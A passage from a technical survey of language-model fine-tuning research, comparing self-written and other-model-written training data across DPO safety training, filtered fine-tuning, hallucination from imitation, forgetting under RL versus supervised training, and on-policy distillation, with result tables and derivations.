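| Llama-2-7B | 51 | 53 | 47 | 39 | 25 | 22 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 56 | 50 | 26 | 30 | 27 | 16 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 31 | 30 | 33 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 56 | 52 | 62 | 17 | 5 | 25 | 3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 69 | 66 | 69 | 45 | 30 | 35 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68 | 66 | 68 | 40 | 39 | 41 | 29 |
| Average | 57 | 54 | 55 | 28 | 22 | 26 | 14 |

Every model was safest after training on pairs it had written entirely itself. The three settings that paired a chosen response from another model with a self-written rejected one were the worst for every model. This was true even when the chosen responses came from GPT-4o, which was far more capable than the models being trained. In a second experiment, with 10,000 prompts from another safety dataset, self-written pairs again produced the safest models.

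With 100 prompts, a measured rate of 27% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between 27% for human-labelled pairs and 16% for self-written ones is uncertain, although the other five models differ in the same direction. The gap between 16% and the 50–64% of the three worst settings is far too large to be chance. The results table has no row for the models before DPO, so it doesn't show whether the worst pairs made the models less safe or just failed to make them safer.

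A second metric, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful, gives a different ranking. On this metric, pairs from the pool of eleven models gave the lowest harmful rate for five of the six trained models and tied with self-written pairs for the sixth. The two metrics differed most for Mistral-7B-v0.3. After training on self-written pairs, 68% of its answers lacked a stock refusal phrase, but GPT-4o rated only 3% as fully harmful.

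The keyword metric misses refusals phrased in unusual words, such as one from Llama-2-7B that called the request "not appropriate for this platform". GPT-4o's judgement is probably more accurate, although counting only the top score ignores answers that are partly harmful. The average score on the five-point scale includes those answers, and it was also best for self-written pairs in all six models.

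The source of the pairs had little effect on average scores on general benchmarks. Wang and colleagues tested this in separate runs, using pairs for 10,000 general prompts from UltraFeedback, and each model's average over five benchmarks varied by at most two points. One of the five, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Scores on it were 4 to 11 points higher with GPT-4o's chosen responses than with self-written pairs, the reverse of the safety results.

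### Learning the author instead of the preference

Wang and colleagues suggest that when the chosen response comes from another model, the model being trained can exploit superficial cues. Two observations fit this explanation. The DPO loss fell to almost zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, but fell slowly on self-written pairs. A simple linear classifier could also tell GPT-4o's chosen responses from the policy's rejected ones almost perfectly, but its scores for chosen and rejected responses overlapped when the policy had written both.

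The first DPO update shows how this can happen. All log-ratios are zero at the start, so the expected update is proportional to the average score of the chosen responses minus the average score of the rejected ones. Suppose the labels contain no information about safety. If the same model wrote both responses in each pair, the two averages are equal and the update is zero, whether or not that model is the policy. If GPT-4o wrote every chosen response and the policy wrote every rejected one, the average score of the rejected responses is zero, so the update has the same direction as supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o's text. Pairs written by two different models therefore change the policy even when the labels contain no information about which response is better.

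The loss can then approach zero before the policy has learned the intended difference. Suppose each response has 100 tokens, and a change of style adds 0.25 to the log-probability of every chosen token and subtracts 0.25 from that of every rejected token. The margin grows by 50. With the β of 0.1 that Wang and colleagues used, DPO's weight on the pair falls from 0.5 to 0.007, which leaves almost no gradient for learning when to refuse.

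Wang and colleagues tested three specific cues without finding one that explained the harmful answers. They started with the pairs that used SafeRLHF's chosen responses, which had given a harmful-answer rate of 51%. Matching the average length of the chosen and rejected responses changed the rate to 49%. Removing stray formatting raised it to 60%, and keeping only pairs whose two responses were equally relevant to the prompt gave 53%. Each test removed only one cue, so the results don't rule out a shortcut, but nobody has shown which cue the models used.

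Across all models and sources, the safest results came at a moderate level of separability. When the classifier could hardly tell a pair's two responses apart, the model learned too little from them. This helps reconcile *More is Less* with the drop in refusals that Razin and colleagues found on self-written pairs. Two refusals from one model differ too little, while using a reward model to pick the best and worst of several responses tends to give a clearer contrast. The foreign pairs that worked in the refusal experiment are also closer to the original SafeRLHF pairs than to the mixed ones, since people had judged both responses.

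SafeRLHF's original pairs are the best evidence that text from other models is not the main problem. The policy wrote neither response in these pairs, yet the average harmful-answer rate was 26%. Replacing the rejected responses with the policy's own, while keeping the chosen ones from SafeRLHF, raised the average to 57% even though the pairs then contained less text from other models. This suggests that the main problem is the mismatch between who wrote the chosen response and who wrote the rejected one.

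But people had compared the responses in the original pairs, whereas in the other set nobody checked whether the SafeRLHF response was safer than the policy's own. None of the three bad settings included such a check. In the four better ones, a person or a reward model had judged both responses, and the two pools did fairly well even though their pairs often mixed authors. The Baichuan2 experiment has the same confound, because GPT-4 compared responses only where one model had written both. A clean test would have a judge label pairs of responses from GPT-4o and the policy. Wang and colleagues describe such a variant but leave it out of their table of safety results.

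The question matters in practice because the labels in the Olmo 3 pairs also depended on which model wrote each response, a large Qwen model or a small one. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports another kind of mismatch, in which models comprehend the two responses in a pair unequally, and finds that this harms safety. To compensate, it adjusts the strength of the update on each response.

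### The quality of the chosen response

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen response matters most, which seems to favour using responses from strong outside models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been through supervised fine-tuning only. For each prompt, they collected five responses from various models and ranked them with a reward model. The table gives results for prompts from UltraFeedback. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-adjusted win rates.

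| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 12.7 | 46.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 |
| Best | Second best | 33.6 | 58.7 |
| Second best | Worst | 30.9 | 61.3 |
| Second worst | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 |

Improving the chosen response from second worst to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, while changing the rejected response from second best to worst added 2.9. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses identical and widened the quality gap between them and the rejected responses, which added 0.8 to 1.4 points.

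Their theory explains why the authors of both halves can still matter. If π_w and π_l are the distributions of the chosen and rejected responses, and the two halves of a pair are independent given the prompt, DPO's loss has its minimum at

$$\pi(y|x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so a response that is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones gains a factor of 1,024. Suppose the label depends only on which model wrote the response. The policy writes every rejected response and refuses harmful requests 60% of the time, while another model writes every chosen response and refuses 50% of the time. The odds of refusing are 1.5 for the policy and 1 for the other model. At the minimum of the DPO loss, the policy's odds become 1.5 × (1/1.5)^10 = 0.026, so training toward a slightly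 less cautious model lowers the policy's refusal rate from 60% to about 2.5%.

This might account for the poor results with SafeRLHF's chosen responses. It doesn't explain the results with GPT-4o's responses, because GPT-4o presumably refused harmful requests more often than the small models did. If the other model refuses 90% of the time, the formula predicts a policy that refuses almost always. The models in *More is Less* refused far less often than that, so either training stopped far from the minimum, as the shortcut explanation suggests, or the models could not represent the predicted policy.

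Pan and colleagues also analyse training in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy generates new rejected ones. For small β, the expected gradient is close to that of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses plus a KL penalty. The rejected responses contribute almost nothing because the average score on fresh samples is zero. In their experiment, the two methods reached 37.6 and 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2, and 79.7% and 79.5% on school arithmetic. In *More is Less*, by contrast, the rejected responses stayed fixed, so they were stale after the first update and DPO kept pushing the policy away from its own earlier answers.

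According to one of their theorems, DPO never changes the probability of a response that is absent from the data. This can't hold for a network whose responses share parameters. In the one-parameter example, the probability of the absent response rose from 33% to 98%.

In these experiments, replacing 10% of the good UltraFeedback data with pairs that included rejected responses the policy wrote itself raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4, but lowered TruthfulQA from 58.6 to 56.7. When the chosen responses were poor, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose by only 1.9 points.

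Pan and colleagues did not test safety or refusals, and a reward model had ranked all five responses to each prompt, so their results don't contradict *More is Less*. Imitating a better author helps on tests of answer quality, including TruthfulQA, but general benchmarks don't measure whether it also teaches a model to refuse.

### Refusal training in 2026

Later work only partly supports using self-written pairs for safety. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, compared SafeRLHF's original pairs with pairs built from 50 of the policy's own responses to each prompt. They used one model to rate helpfulness and another to rate harm, and preferred safe, informative responses over harmful ones. Their harmful-answer rate on AdvBench includes every answer that scored 3 or more.

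| Model | Original pairs | Self-written pairs | Original, after further tuning | Self-written, after further tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 66.3% | 58.1% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 7.6% | 3.5% | 48.5% | 45.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.1% | 0.2% | 75.4% | 71.3% |

Self-written pairs gave lower rates for two models, and for the third both rates were close to zero. But the method of choosing responses changed along with the model that wrote them. The writer hardly changed for Alpaca-7B, which had also written the original pairs that Zhang and colleagues used, so its eight-point improvement must come mainly from better selection. The last two columns show the rates after ordinary fine-tuning on harmless instructions, which removed much of the safety training regardless of which pairs the models had used.

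*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) reports three failed attempts to make a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. Two used pairs from other sources, and one used pairs that the model had written, with a refusal as the chosen response and a harmful answer as the rejected one.

After training on self-written pairs, the model refused none of 16 unseen harmful prompts, and in a direct check it complied with all four of the training prompts tested. Yet during training it had ranked nearly every pair correctly, and the reported margin, which includes the factor β = 0.1, had reached 1.03. The odds of the chosen refusal against the rejected answer had therefore grown by a factor of about e^10.3, or 30,000. Most of this growth came from the refusals becoming about 5,000 times as likely, so displacement did not cause the failure.

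A refusal can start out so unlikely that even a 5,000-fold increase in its probability leaves it too rare to appear. Menezes and colleagues conclude that one can tell little about a model's behaviour from its training margin without sampling from the model. They finally got the model to refuse through supervised fine-tuning on a mix of refusals and ordinary helpful answers, after which it refused 97.2% of 218 unseen harmful prompts.

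## Fine-tuning on the model's own good answers and on human answers

Supervised fine-tuning lowers the negative log-probability of the answers in its training set. If the model has just written those answers and a program has removed the wrong ones, each training step is a policy-gradient step with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. If a person or another model wrote them, the same loss trains the model to imitate that author, and it can learn to state facts that its own knowledge doesn't support. Two groups reported in 2025 that models forget less of their earlier abilities when they train on their own fresh answers, but the training runs they compared also differed in ways other than who wrote the answers.

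### Filtering as a policy gradient

Let r(y) be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Filtered fine-tuning draws answers from a sampler μ, discards the wrong ones and moves the parameters along

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\right]$$

If μ = π, this is the policy gradient of the expected reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, the expected reward is the probability of a correct answer, so training performs gradient ascent on the success rate. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) calls this update "1–0 Reinforce". Le Roux and colleagues place several well-known methods in the same family, including STaR and ReST, which train a model on filtered answers from itself or a recent version.

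The size of the step depends on how the update is averaged. Dividing by the number of answers generated gives the gradient of the success rate. Dividing by the number kept for each prompt gives, in large samples, the gradient of the logarithm of the success rate, so prompts that the model rarely solves count for more. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) cites a general result by Davis and Recht that, with 0/1 rewards, several popular reinforcement-learning methods perform gradient ascent on some increasing function of the success probability.

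Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, A and B, and a wrong answer, C, each with its own logit. The table compares the expected logit updates on the policy's own samples with those on samples from a source that produces A 90% of the time and B 10%.

| Answer | Policy's probability | Update, own samples | Update, other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.1 | +0.06 | +0.8 |
| B (correct) | 0.3 | +0.18 | −0.2 |
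| C (wrong) | 0.6 | −0.24 | −0.6 |

Training on the policy's own samples makes both correct answers more likely, because each answer's update is its probability times the difference between its reward and the success rate of 0.4. When the samples come from the other source, each answer's update is its probability under the source minus its probability under the policy. B becomes less likely, even though it is correct and appears in the data, because the policy already produces it more often than the source does.

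*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the gradients of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. To give them the same form, one can rewrite the foreign-source update as an average over the policy's own samples. Each answer's weight, μ/π, then acts as its reward, which is 9 for A, 1/3 for B and 0 for C. The average reward is 1, so B counts as below average.

A weaker link to the success rate holds for any source that can write every correct answer the policy can. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) derives it, following Qin and Springenberg, from the inequality w ≥ 1 + log w:

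$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[r(y)\left(1+\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}\right)\right]$$

Filtered fine-tuning raises the right-hand side of the inequality, which is a lower bound on the success rate. On the policy's own samples, the two sides have the same value and gradient. With the other source in the example, the right-hand side is −0.87 and the success rate is 0.4. Since a success rate can't be negative, the bound guarantees nothing at that point.

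### How imitation can teach guessing

In *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021), Leo Gao argued that imitation goes wrong when the author's words depend on a fact that the author knows and the model doesn't. The best the model can do is guess the fact from its prior beliefs and then write as confidently as someone who had looked it up.

For example, suppose the training set contains biographies of obscure people, each stating a birthplace, and the model can narrow a person's birthplace down to ten equally likely towns. The loss is lowest if the model names each town 10% of the time and never writes "I don't know", because the author never did. The model will then name the wrong town 90% of the time, in the author's confident tone.

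Gao expected reinforcement learning to correct this, since an overconfident model earns less reward. Whether it does depends on the reward. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0, guessing among the ten towns earns −0.8 on average, so the model should abstain. Filtered fine-tuning gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess earns 0.1 on average and abstaining earns 0. The filter discards every "I don't know" and keeps about one guess in ten, so training on the model's own correct answers can also teach it to guess.

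### The experiments of 2024

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?". They asked the base model, PaLM 2-S, each question 170 times, using ten sets of worked examples across the prompts. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

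The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped at the best point on a development set, after 5 to 10 passes over the data, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the model had learned every example, and the unknown ones had done clear harm. A simple regression described test accuracy well:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)}=36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

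Here k is the share of the dataset made up of known facts that the model has learned, and u is the corresponding share for unknown facts. According to the formula, when half the dataset is unknown facts, learning that half lowers accuracy by about 4 points. Measured accuracy with such a dataset fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes. When the model was trained on unknown facts alone, its accuracy on the best-known questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% at the end. Accuracy also fell, though less, on questions about types of relation absent from the training data.

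Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented the decline. The model then answered 56–59% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right, however long training went on. All these results come from one model.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied questions that the model could not answer before fine-tuning. They proposed that a model learns one general-purpose guess from its unfamiliar training examples and uses it when a new question is unfamiliar. They tested this with Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by changing the training data so that the answer to unfamiliar questions was B half the time and C the other half. The answers to familiar questions stayed evenly spread over the four letters. On unfamiliar test questions, the trained model's predictions moved towards half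 B and half C.

Labelling the unfamiliar trivia questions in the training data "I don't know" led the model to give that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" labels were put on randomly chosen examples instead, the model abstained at about the same rate on easy and hard questions.

They found the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own samples. Correct answers received a reward of 2 and wrong ones −3. When abstaining also received −3, the model guessed at random on unfamiliar questions, and when abstaining received 0, it abstained. Training on fresh samples from the model therefore doesn't prevent guessing unless guessing has a lower expected reward than abstaining.

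The source of the training text also mattered when Kang and colleagues trained two reward models to judge biographies and plot summaries. One learned from labelled responses by GPT-3.5, which could contain true facts that Llama 2 did not know, and it came to overrate unfamiliar claims. The other learned from Llama 2's own labelled responses, in which unfamiliar claims were mostly false, and it did not overrate them. After reinforcement learning with the first reward model, 53% of the facts in biographies and 54% in plot summaries were true. With the second, the figures were 64% for biographies and 80% for plot summaries. Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 47% for biographies and 45% for plot summaries.

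### Lost facts and missing facts

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) suggests that two processes are involved. The paper reproduced the loss of known facts with smaller open models. When Qwen 2.5 1.5B was fine-tuned on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, it at first correctly answered 93% of the held-out questions it could answer before fine-tuning. Its accuracy on them then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown facts.

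Kaplan and colleagues tested whether all unknown facts do the same harm, as they should if the model is simply learning to answer regardless of what it knows. They taught it invented places in real countries, some with name-like labels such as "Bergadena" and others with random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both sets completely. With a million facts, held-out accuracy fell by 39 points for the name-like places and by at most 4 for the identifiers. With 10,000 facts, labels between these two extremes did intermediate damage, which was greater the more similarly the model represented them to real city names. New facts thus seem to overwrite old ones that the model represents similarly.

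This is good evidence against guessing as the main cause of *lost* facts. It doesn't bear on Gao's argument about facts the model never had, because Kaplan and colleagues measured only questions the model could already answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that newly learned answers become more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

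Kaplan and colleagues also reduced the drop in held-out accuracy while still training on the foreign text. They penalized the model for moving away from an earlier snapshot of itself, measured by the KL divergence at each token of the training answers. The drop shrank from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. On Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset, the drop shrank from 7.4 points to 1.7.

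For longer answers, one might expect that training a model on text it wrote itself would avoid the problem. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler et al., 2026) compared several ways of doing this, using Qwen3-4B-Base and 3,468 human-written answers from the Open Assistant dataset. Each trained model then described 500 entities of many kinds (the WildHalu test) and wrote 500 biographies. The table gives the share of each model's claims that a fact-checking pipeline supported, and the number of refusals.

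| Training answers to factual prompts | WildHalu, supported | WildHalu, refusals | Biographies, supported | Biographies, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 76.6% | 2 | 36.0% | 4 |
| Base model's own, unchecked | 73.0% | 6 | 34.0% | 6 |
| Base model's own, checked against Wikipedia | 80.1% | 1 | 42.3% | 6 |
| Human-written, cut to what the base model can recall | 84.2% | 55 | 56.2% | 252 |

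The base model's unchecked answers were no better as training data than the human ones, because they contained its own errors. The best method started from human answers and asked the base model five questions about each factual claim, sampling two answers to each question. It kept a claim only if the model recalled it consistently, and GPT-5-mini then rewrote the answer to remove the other claims. About 79% of the claims were kept, and removing the rest was enough to change the trained model's behaviour. For factual accuracy, it seems to matter more whether the base model can already recall the claims in an answer than whether a human or the model wrote it.

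The model in the last row gained accuracy but refused to write half of the biographies, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Some of the rise in accuracy must come from declining the hard cases, and Becker and colleagues describe the result as a more cautious policy. Most of the refusals, however, were for people about whom the model trained on human answers made things up.

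The wording of training answers can matter even on tasks that don't test factual knowledge. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B solved 92.5% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems before fine-tuning, 83.1% after training on the dataset's solutions and 94.6% after training on its own solutions. The paper attributes the fall to the difference between the dataset's style of reasoning and the model's.

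### RL's Razor

The lost facts are an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task erodes older abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how much forgetting reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning cause. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For supervised fine-tuning, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics answers and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers, and the researchers filtered both sets for correctness. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty.

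They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between the new task and six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on the benchmarks, while supervised fine-tuning improved it but weakened older abilities. Larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off in supervised fine-tuning.

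They propose that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers on the new task move from the original model's, measured by KL(π₀‖π), where π₀ is the starting policy and π is the fine-tuned one. In a small image-classification task, a curve fitted to this KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods, while the size of the parameter change explained at most 58%. In the language-model experiments, the KL explained 71%.

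Shenfeld and colleagues used two controls to test whether forgetting depends on who wrote the training text or on how far training moves the model. In the small task, many labellings counted as correct, and they could compute the correct one closest to the original model's predictions. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the other control, supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between learning the new task and keeping older abilities. Training on targets close to the original model's predictions therefore protects older abilities even if the model being trained didn't write those targets.

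Another experiment on the chemistry questions varied the source of the samples and the use of wrong answers separately. Filtered fine-tuning on fresh samples behaved like GRPO, even though it ignores wrong answers. SimPO, a preference loss that uses wrong answers from fixed pairs, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it uses wrong answers.

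Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient with a 0/1 reward converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting one in KL(π‖π₀). In the three-answer example, that policy keeps A and B in their original proportions, 25% and 75%. But the proof requires each round to fit the kept answers exactly, or with errors whose sum stays finite. Small gradient steps don't meet this condition. With such steps, B's logit in the example grows faster than A's, and when the success rate reaches 99%, the policy gives B 95% of the time and A 4%.

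The example still supports the broader claim that training on fresh samples stays closer to the starting policy than imitation does, though not as close as an always-correct policy can be. The divergence from the starting policy is 0.92 for the closest always-correct policy, 1.20 for one that always gives B, and 1.87 for one that copies the other source.

### Retaining by Doing

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models. They trained each on instruction following, MMLU or Countdown puzzles. The answers for ordinary supervised fine-tuning came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and were filtered for correctness. The table gives the gain on the trained task and then the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

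| Model and trained task | Supervised, 70B model's answers | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
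| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

REINFORCE here uses 0/1 rewards and no advantage estimate, so apart from any KL penalty it is filtered fine-tuning on fresh samples. The last row is the most useful comparison because supervised fine-tuning and REINFORCE made similar gains, but supervised fine-tuning lost 29 points on other tasks while REINFORCE lost none. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO changed little, except for Llama models trained on instruction following.

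Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on correct answers that the models themselves had written before training, but this did not prevent forgetting. After training on MMLU this way, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 points when it trained on the 70B model's answers and 0.3 with GRPO. Having the model write new answers at the start of each pass over the data removed most of the forgetting, and accuracy on the trained task was about the same as with the 70B model's answers, or better.

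The result for stale answers fits poorly with the explanation in *RL's Razor*. The starting model's correct answers, in their original proportions, form the always-correct distribution closest to that model, so a model that fit them perfectly should forget very little. In practice, the model trained on them for MMLU moved about ten times as far from its starting point as the GRPO model did, measured by KL(π₀‖π). This is probably because two passes over at most five answers per prompt taught it those particular texts rather than the distribution they were sampled from. Chen and colleagues also found only a moderate correlation, 0.52, between the divergence and forgetting.

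Their own explanation, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also presents, is that supervised fine-tuning lowers the forward KL divergence and reinforcement learning lowers the reverse KL. They simulated a policy with two bell curves, one for old abilities and one for the new task. Minimising the forward KL took probability from the old curve to cover the new task, and the overlap with the old abilities fell by 0.12. Minimising the reverse KL mostly moved the second curve to the new task. With a single curve, minimising the reverse KL reduced the overlap more than minimising the forward KL did (0.70 against 0.64). Minimising the reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from the policy's starting point.

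### What else changed in these comparisons

Comparing GRPO with supervised fine-tuning changes the loss and the use of the reward as well as who wrote the answers. GRPO lowers the probability of wrong answers and weights each answer by its advantage, while supervised fine-tuning weights all kept answers equally. The comparisons with REINFORCE and 1–0 Reinforce remove most of this difference, but the step size still differs.

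In the three-answer example, the absolute values of the updates sum to 1.6 on the other source and 0.48 on the policy's own samples, so imitation takes a step more than three times as large at the same learning rate. Updates on fresh samples also shrink as the success rate approaches 1, whereas imitation continues until the policy matches its source. Common optimisers such as AdamW rescale gradients, which removes part of this difference but does not guarantee that the policy changes by the same amount in both cases.

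Chen and colleagues' simulation has this problem. The forward-KL run that learned the new task used a learning rate of 0.15, while the reverse-KL run used 0.01, a rate at which forward KL did not learn the task. For language models trained on their own stale answers, cutting the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.00001 reduced forgetting but also reduced gains on the trained task, even after ten passes. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the learning rate for both methods, which makes their comparison fairer, though they tried nothing below 0.00001 in the language-model experiments. A controlled distillation study, covered in the next section, found that the learning rate governs forgetting.

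These objections apply less to the comparison between stale and refreshed answers in *Retaining by Doing*. Both kinds of run used the same loss and filter, and their answers originally came from the same model. Refreshing the answers led to less forgetting, even though those runs could continue for more passes.

### Training towards a written constitution

Most of this evidence concerns accuracy. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests among their tasks, but an average drop can't show how refusals changed. Kirkby and O'Neill give a more direct comparison in Baseten's *Dense, on-policy, or both?* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in five ways to follow a shortened version of the constitution Anthropic wrote to describe how its Claude models should behave. The prompts came from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and the model being trained never saw the constitution.

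For reinforcement learning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's answers against the constitution. Two forms of supervised fine-tuning trained the model on its own answers after it had revised them over several rounds. The critiques came from Sonnet 4.6 in one form and from a copy of the model in the other. In self-distillation, the teacher was a frozen copy of the model with the constitution in its prompt. The teacher scored every token of answers written by the student in one version and by the teacher itself in the other.

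Kirkby and O'Neill tested whether the models notice when a question makes no sense, using 50 nonsensical questions from BullshitBench. Only self-distillation on the student's own answers improved on the starting model, and it brought the 4-billion-parameter model level with Gemini 3 Pro. Reinforcement learning, self-distillation on the teacher's answers and fine-tuning on self-critiqued answers made no difference. The improved model refused none of the 50 sensible questions written as a control.

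The two forms of self-distillation are the cleanest comparison because they share a teacher and an objective, and both stop changing the student if its probabilities equal the teacher's. The difference in their results suggests that the source of the answers affected how far training got in 150 steps. But the test covers one small model, and with 50 questions a rate near one half has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. It also measures only one trait, pushing back on nonsense, which the constitution supports only indirectly through its principles on honesty. Kirkby and O'Neill say that their result does not show that the model has fully learned the constitution.

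## Distillation on the student's text and on the teacher's

Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities for the next token. Either model can generate the training text, and either KL direction can measure the mismatch. When the two models are nearly alike, both directions give nearly the same update. When they differ, the forward KL works about equally well on either model's text, while the reverse KL often fails on the teacher's. In the most controlled comparison so far, the learning rate affected forgetting far more than which model generated the text. A teacher can also pass on traits that don't show in the text, even if the student generates all of it.

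### Two choices that are often merged

The student, π_S, is the policy being trained, and the teacher, π_T, stays fixed. At each position in a response, both models take the same prefix (the prompt and the tokens so far) and assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The loss is the KL divergence between these two distributions, averaged over positions. The teacher writes the responses in off-policy distillation, while the student writes them in on-policy distillation, as Muse Glimmer 30B did in the later part of its training.

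The forward KL is KL(π_T‖π_S) and the reverse KL is KL(π_S‖π_T). Developers usually compute the forward KL on the teacher's text and the reverse KL on the student's. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar point out in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) that these pairings are optional. A program that has both models' full distributions can compute either divergence at any prefix, whoever wrote it.

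The usual pairings, forward KL on the teacher's text and reverse KL on the student's, are justified because they give the KL between whole responses. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the whole-response forward KL is the sum of the token-level forward KLs, averaged over the teacher's text. The same holds for reverse KL when averaged over the student's text. The other two pairings equal neither whole-response divergence, although they are also zero when the student matches the teacher at every prefix.

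### Where the updates agree

Storing full distributions takes a lot of memory when responses are long, so many systems use only the token that the student wrote and reward it by the log-ratio log(π_T/π_S). *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes this method. It puts the k1 estimate in the reward, with the teacher as the reference model, so on average the update is exactly the one that lowers the full-vocabulary reverse KL at that prefix.

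If the tokens come from the teacher, the same rule lowers a different loss, half the mean squared log-ratio under the teacher's probabilities. With only two tokens, suppose the teacher gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.01. The expected update to the first token's log-odds is 0.067 if the tokens come from the student and 4.01 if they come from the teacher, about 60 times as large. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's tokens uses the score without the log-ratio, which gives the forward-KL update.

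The two KL directions nearly agree when the student is close to the teacher. Up to third-order terms, both equal

$$\frac12\sum_v\frac{(\pi_S(v)-\pi_T(v))^2}{\pi_T(v)}$$

With two tokens, a student at 0.50 and a teacher at 0.55, the forward KL is 0.00501 and the reverse KL is 0.00503.

### What the on-policy update leaves out

The usual on-policy update treats the student's text as fixed data, so it ignores how a token changes the text that follows, as does a token-level KL penalty in the loss. The update therefore doesn't discourage openings that lead to text on which the student and teacher disagree. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls the missing part of the gradient the occupancy gradient.

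If the occupancy gradient opposes the rest of the gradient strongly enough, the loss can stop falling, or rise, while the student improves its predictions on the current text. Off-policy distillation avoids this problem because the teacher's text doesn't depend on the student's parameters.

### How hard each direction pushes

Piskorz and colleagues derive the gradients with respect to the student's logit z_v for token v:

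$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\|\pi_S)}{\partial z_v}=\pi_S(v)-\pi_T(v)$$

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S\|\pi_T)}{\partial z_v}=\pi_S(v)\left[\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S\|\pi_T)\right]$$

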